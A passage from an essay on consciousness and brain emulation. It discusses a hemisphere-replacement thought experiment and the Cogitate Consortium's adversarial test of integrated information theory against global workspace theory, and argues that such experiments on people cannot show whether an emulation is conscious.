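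This is cleverer than replacing a small area, because it raises the question of where the experience of the left half could be if it isn't in the machine. But Anna can report only details that have reached her speaking hemisphere. If we ask for the number on a door to her left, the machine sends it across and she reads it out. If we ask whether the left half of the room looks rich and detailed, the machine sends whatever signals her right hemisphere would have sent, and she says yes. She might have been seeing the door all along, or she might get the information only when she needs it and believe she had been seeing it.

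If the machine is an ordinary computer, IIT implies that it can't join Anna's hemisphere in a single conscious whole. She would then experience only half of the room but sincerely describe all of it. A functionalist thinks that she would experience both halves. Both views predict that she would say the same things.

The same difficulty applies to the chip and the hemisphere. If the replacement preserves function, it also preserves the reports. If it doesn't, the change in function alone may explain the change in the reports.

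### A test in living brains

Theories of consciousness sometimes disagree about what will happen in an ordinary human brain. The Cogitate Consortium tested such disagreements in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory, and other researchers run the experiment.

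The consortium showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The pictures were easy to see, and the participants watched for a few targets among them. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (which tracks blood flow), magnetoencephalography (which picks up the brain's magnetic fields) and electrodes inside the brains of patients with epilepsy.

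IIT's supporters expected the back of the cortex to matter most, because its grid-like wiring should give it a high Φ. Supporters of the neuronal version of global workspace theory expected the prefrontal cortex, at the front, to take part in the broadcast. In outline, the results were:

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
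| Where is there information about what the person sees? | At the back, with nothing essential at the front | At the front as well | Information in both, but the front carried little about some features, such as which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture does | A burst when the picture appears and another when it goes | Lasting activity at the back, and generally no burst when the picture went |
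| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Front and back, briefly | Some synchrony between front and back, but no lasting synchrony at the back |

Hoel counts the collaboration as a failure and notes that it led critics to accuse IIT of pseudoscience. That judgement is harsh, because the experiment's results were more probable on some claims than on others, which isn't true of any of the emulation's remarks about headaches. Suppose workspace theory gave the burst at the end an 80 per cent chance and a rival gave it 30. When the burst doesn't appear, we should multiply the odds in favour of workspace theory over the rival by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The effect on the theory as a whole would be smaller, because its supporters can say that the broadcast is essential and the burst at the end is not.

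The experiment could do this because both sides agreed that a healthy adult looking at a clear picture of a face has the experience of seeing a face. They disagreed about what her brain would be doing, which the researchers could measure. But with Anna's emulation, everyone can agree about every spike and still disagree about whether there is any experience.

### Carrying the verdict over to a simulation

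Further experiments of this kind might overwhelmingly favour workspace theory. The researchers might then find in Anna's emulation a simulated workspace that broadcasts just as hers does. Could they conclude that the emulation is conscious?

A simulation's results could favour one position over another if consciousness consists in broadcasting information throughout a system. But the experiments would have shown only that broadcasting accompanies consciousness in living people. The theory that consciousness is broadcasting and the theory that it is broadcasting by living cells predict the same recordings from every participant. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, so the recordings favour neither theory, however many people take part.

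*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* uses Jonathan Birch's distinction between two readings of workspace theory. On the cautious reading, broadcasting is enough for consciousness in healthy adults, but the theory implies nothing about systems unlike us. On the ambitious reading, broadcasting among specialised systems could be evidence of consciousness in anything that does it, including a machine. Experiments on people can support the cautious reading. To extend their findings to the emulation, researchers would have to assume that nothing else the participants had in common was necessary for consciousness.

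Experimental results favouring IIT would count against the emulation being conscious, but the inference would have a similar gap. The weak version of the theory holds that integration in the brain goes with consciousness, while the strong version holds that an experience is identical with a causal structure. Only the strong version implies that an ordinary computer running Anna's emulation feels almost nothing, and an experiment could support the weak version while leaving the strong one in doubt.

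We often reasonably extend what we learn from one kind of thing to another. Physicists can draw conclusions about the stars from hydrogen in a laboratory because starlight gives them a separate check on what a star contains. If the emulation gave us some separate sign of experience, we could check such an inference in the same way, but its reports are the only sign we have, and all the positions predict them.

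An emulation could still help researchers design better experiments on people. They could search it for a picture or a moment for which two theories make very different predictions about Anna's brain, then test those predictions on her. Researchers are already testing IIT's claim that silent neurons contribute to experience, and the emulation might show which silent cells to disable. But if disabling them left every other spike in Anna's brain unchanged, she would still say exactly what she said before. The experimenters would have to find cells whose loss eventually changed what she told them, and then work out whether it had changed her experience or only her report of it.
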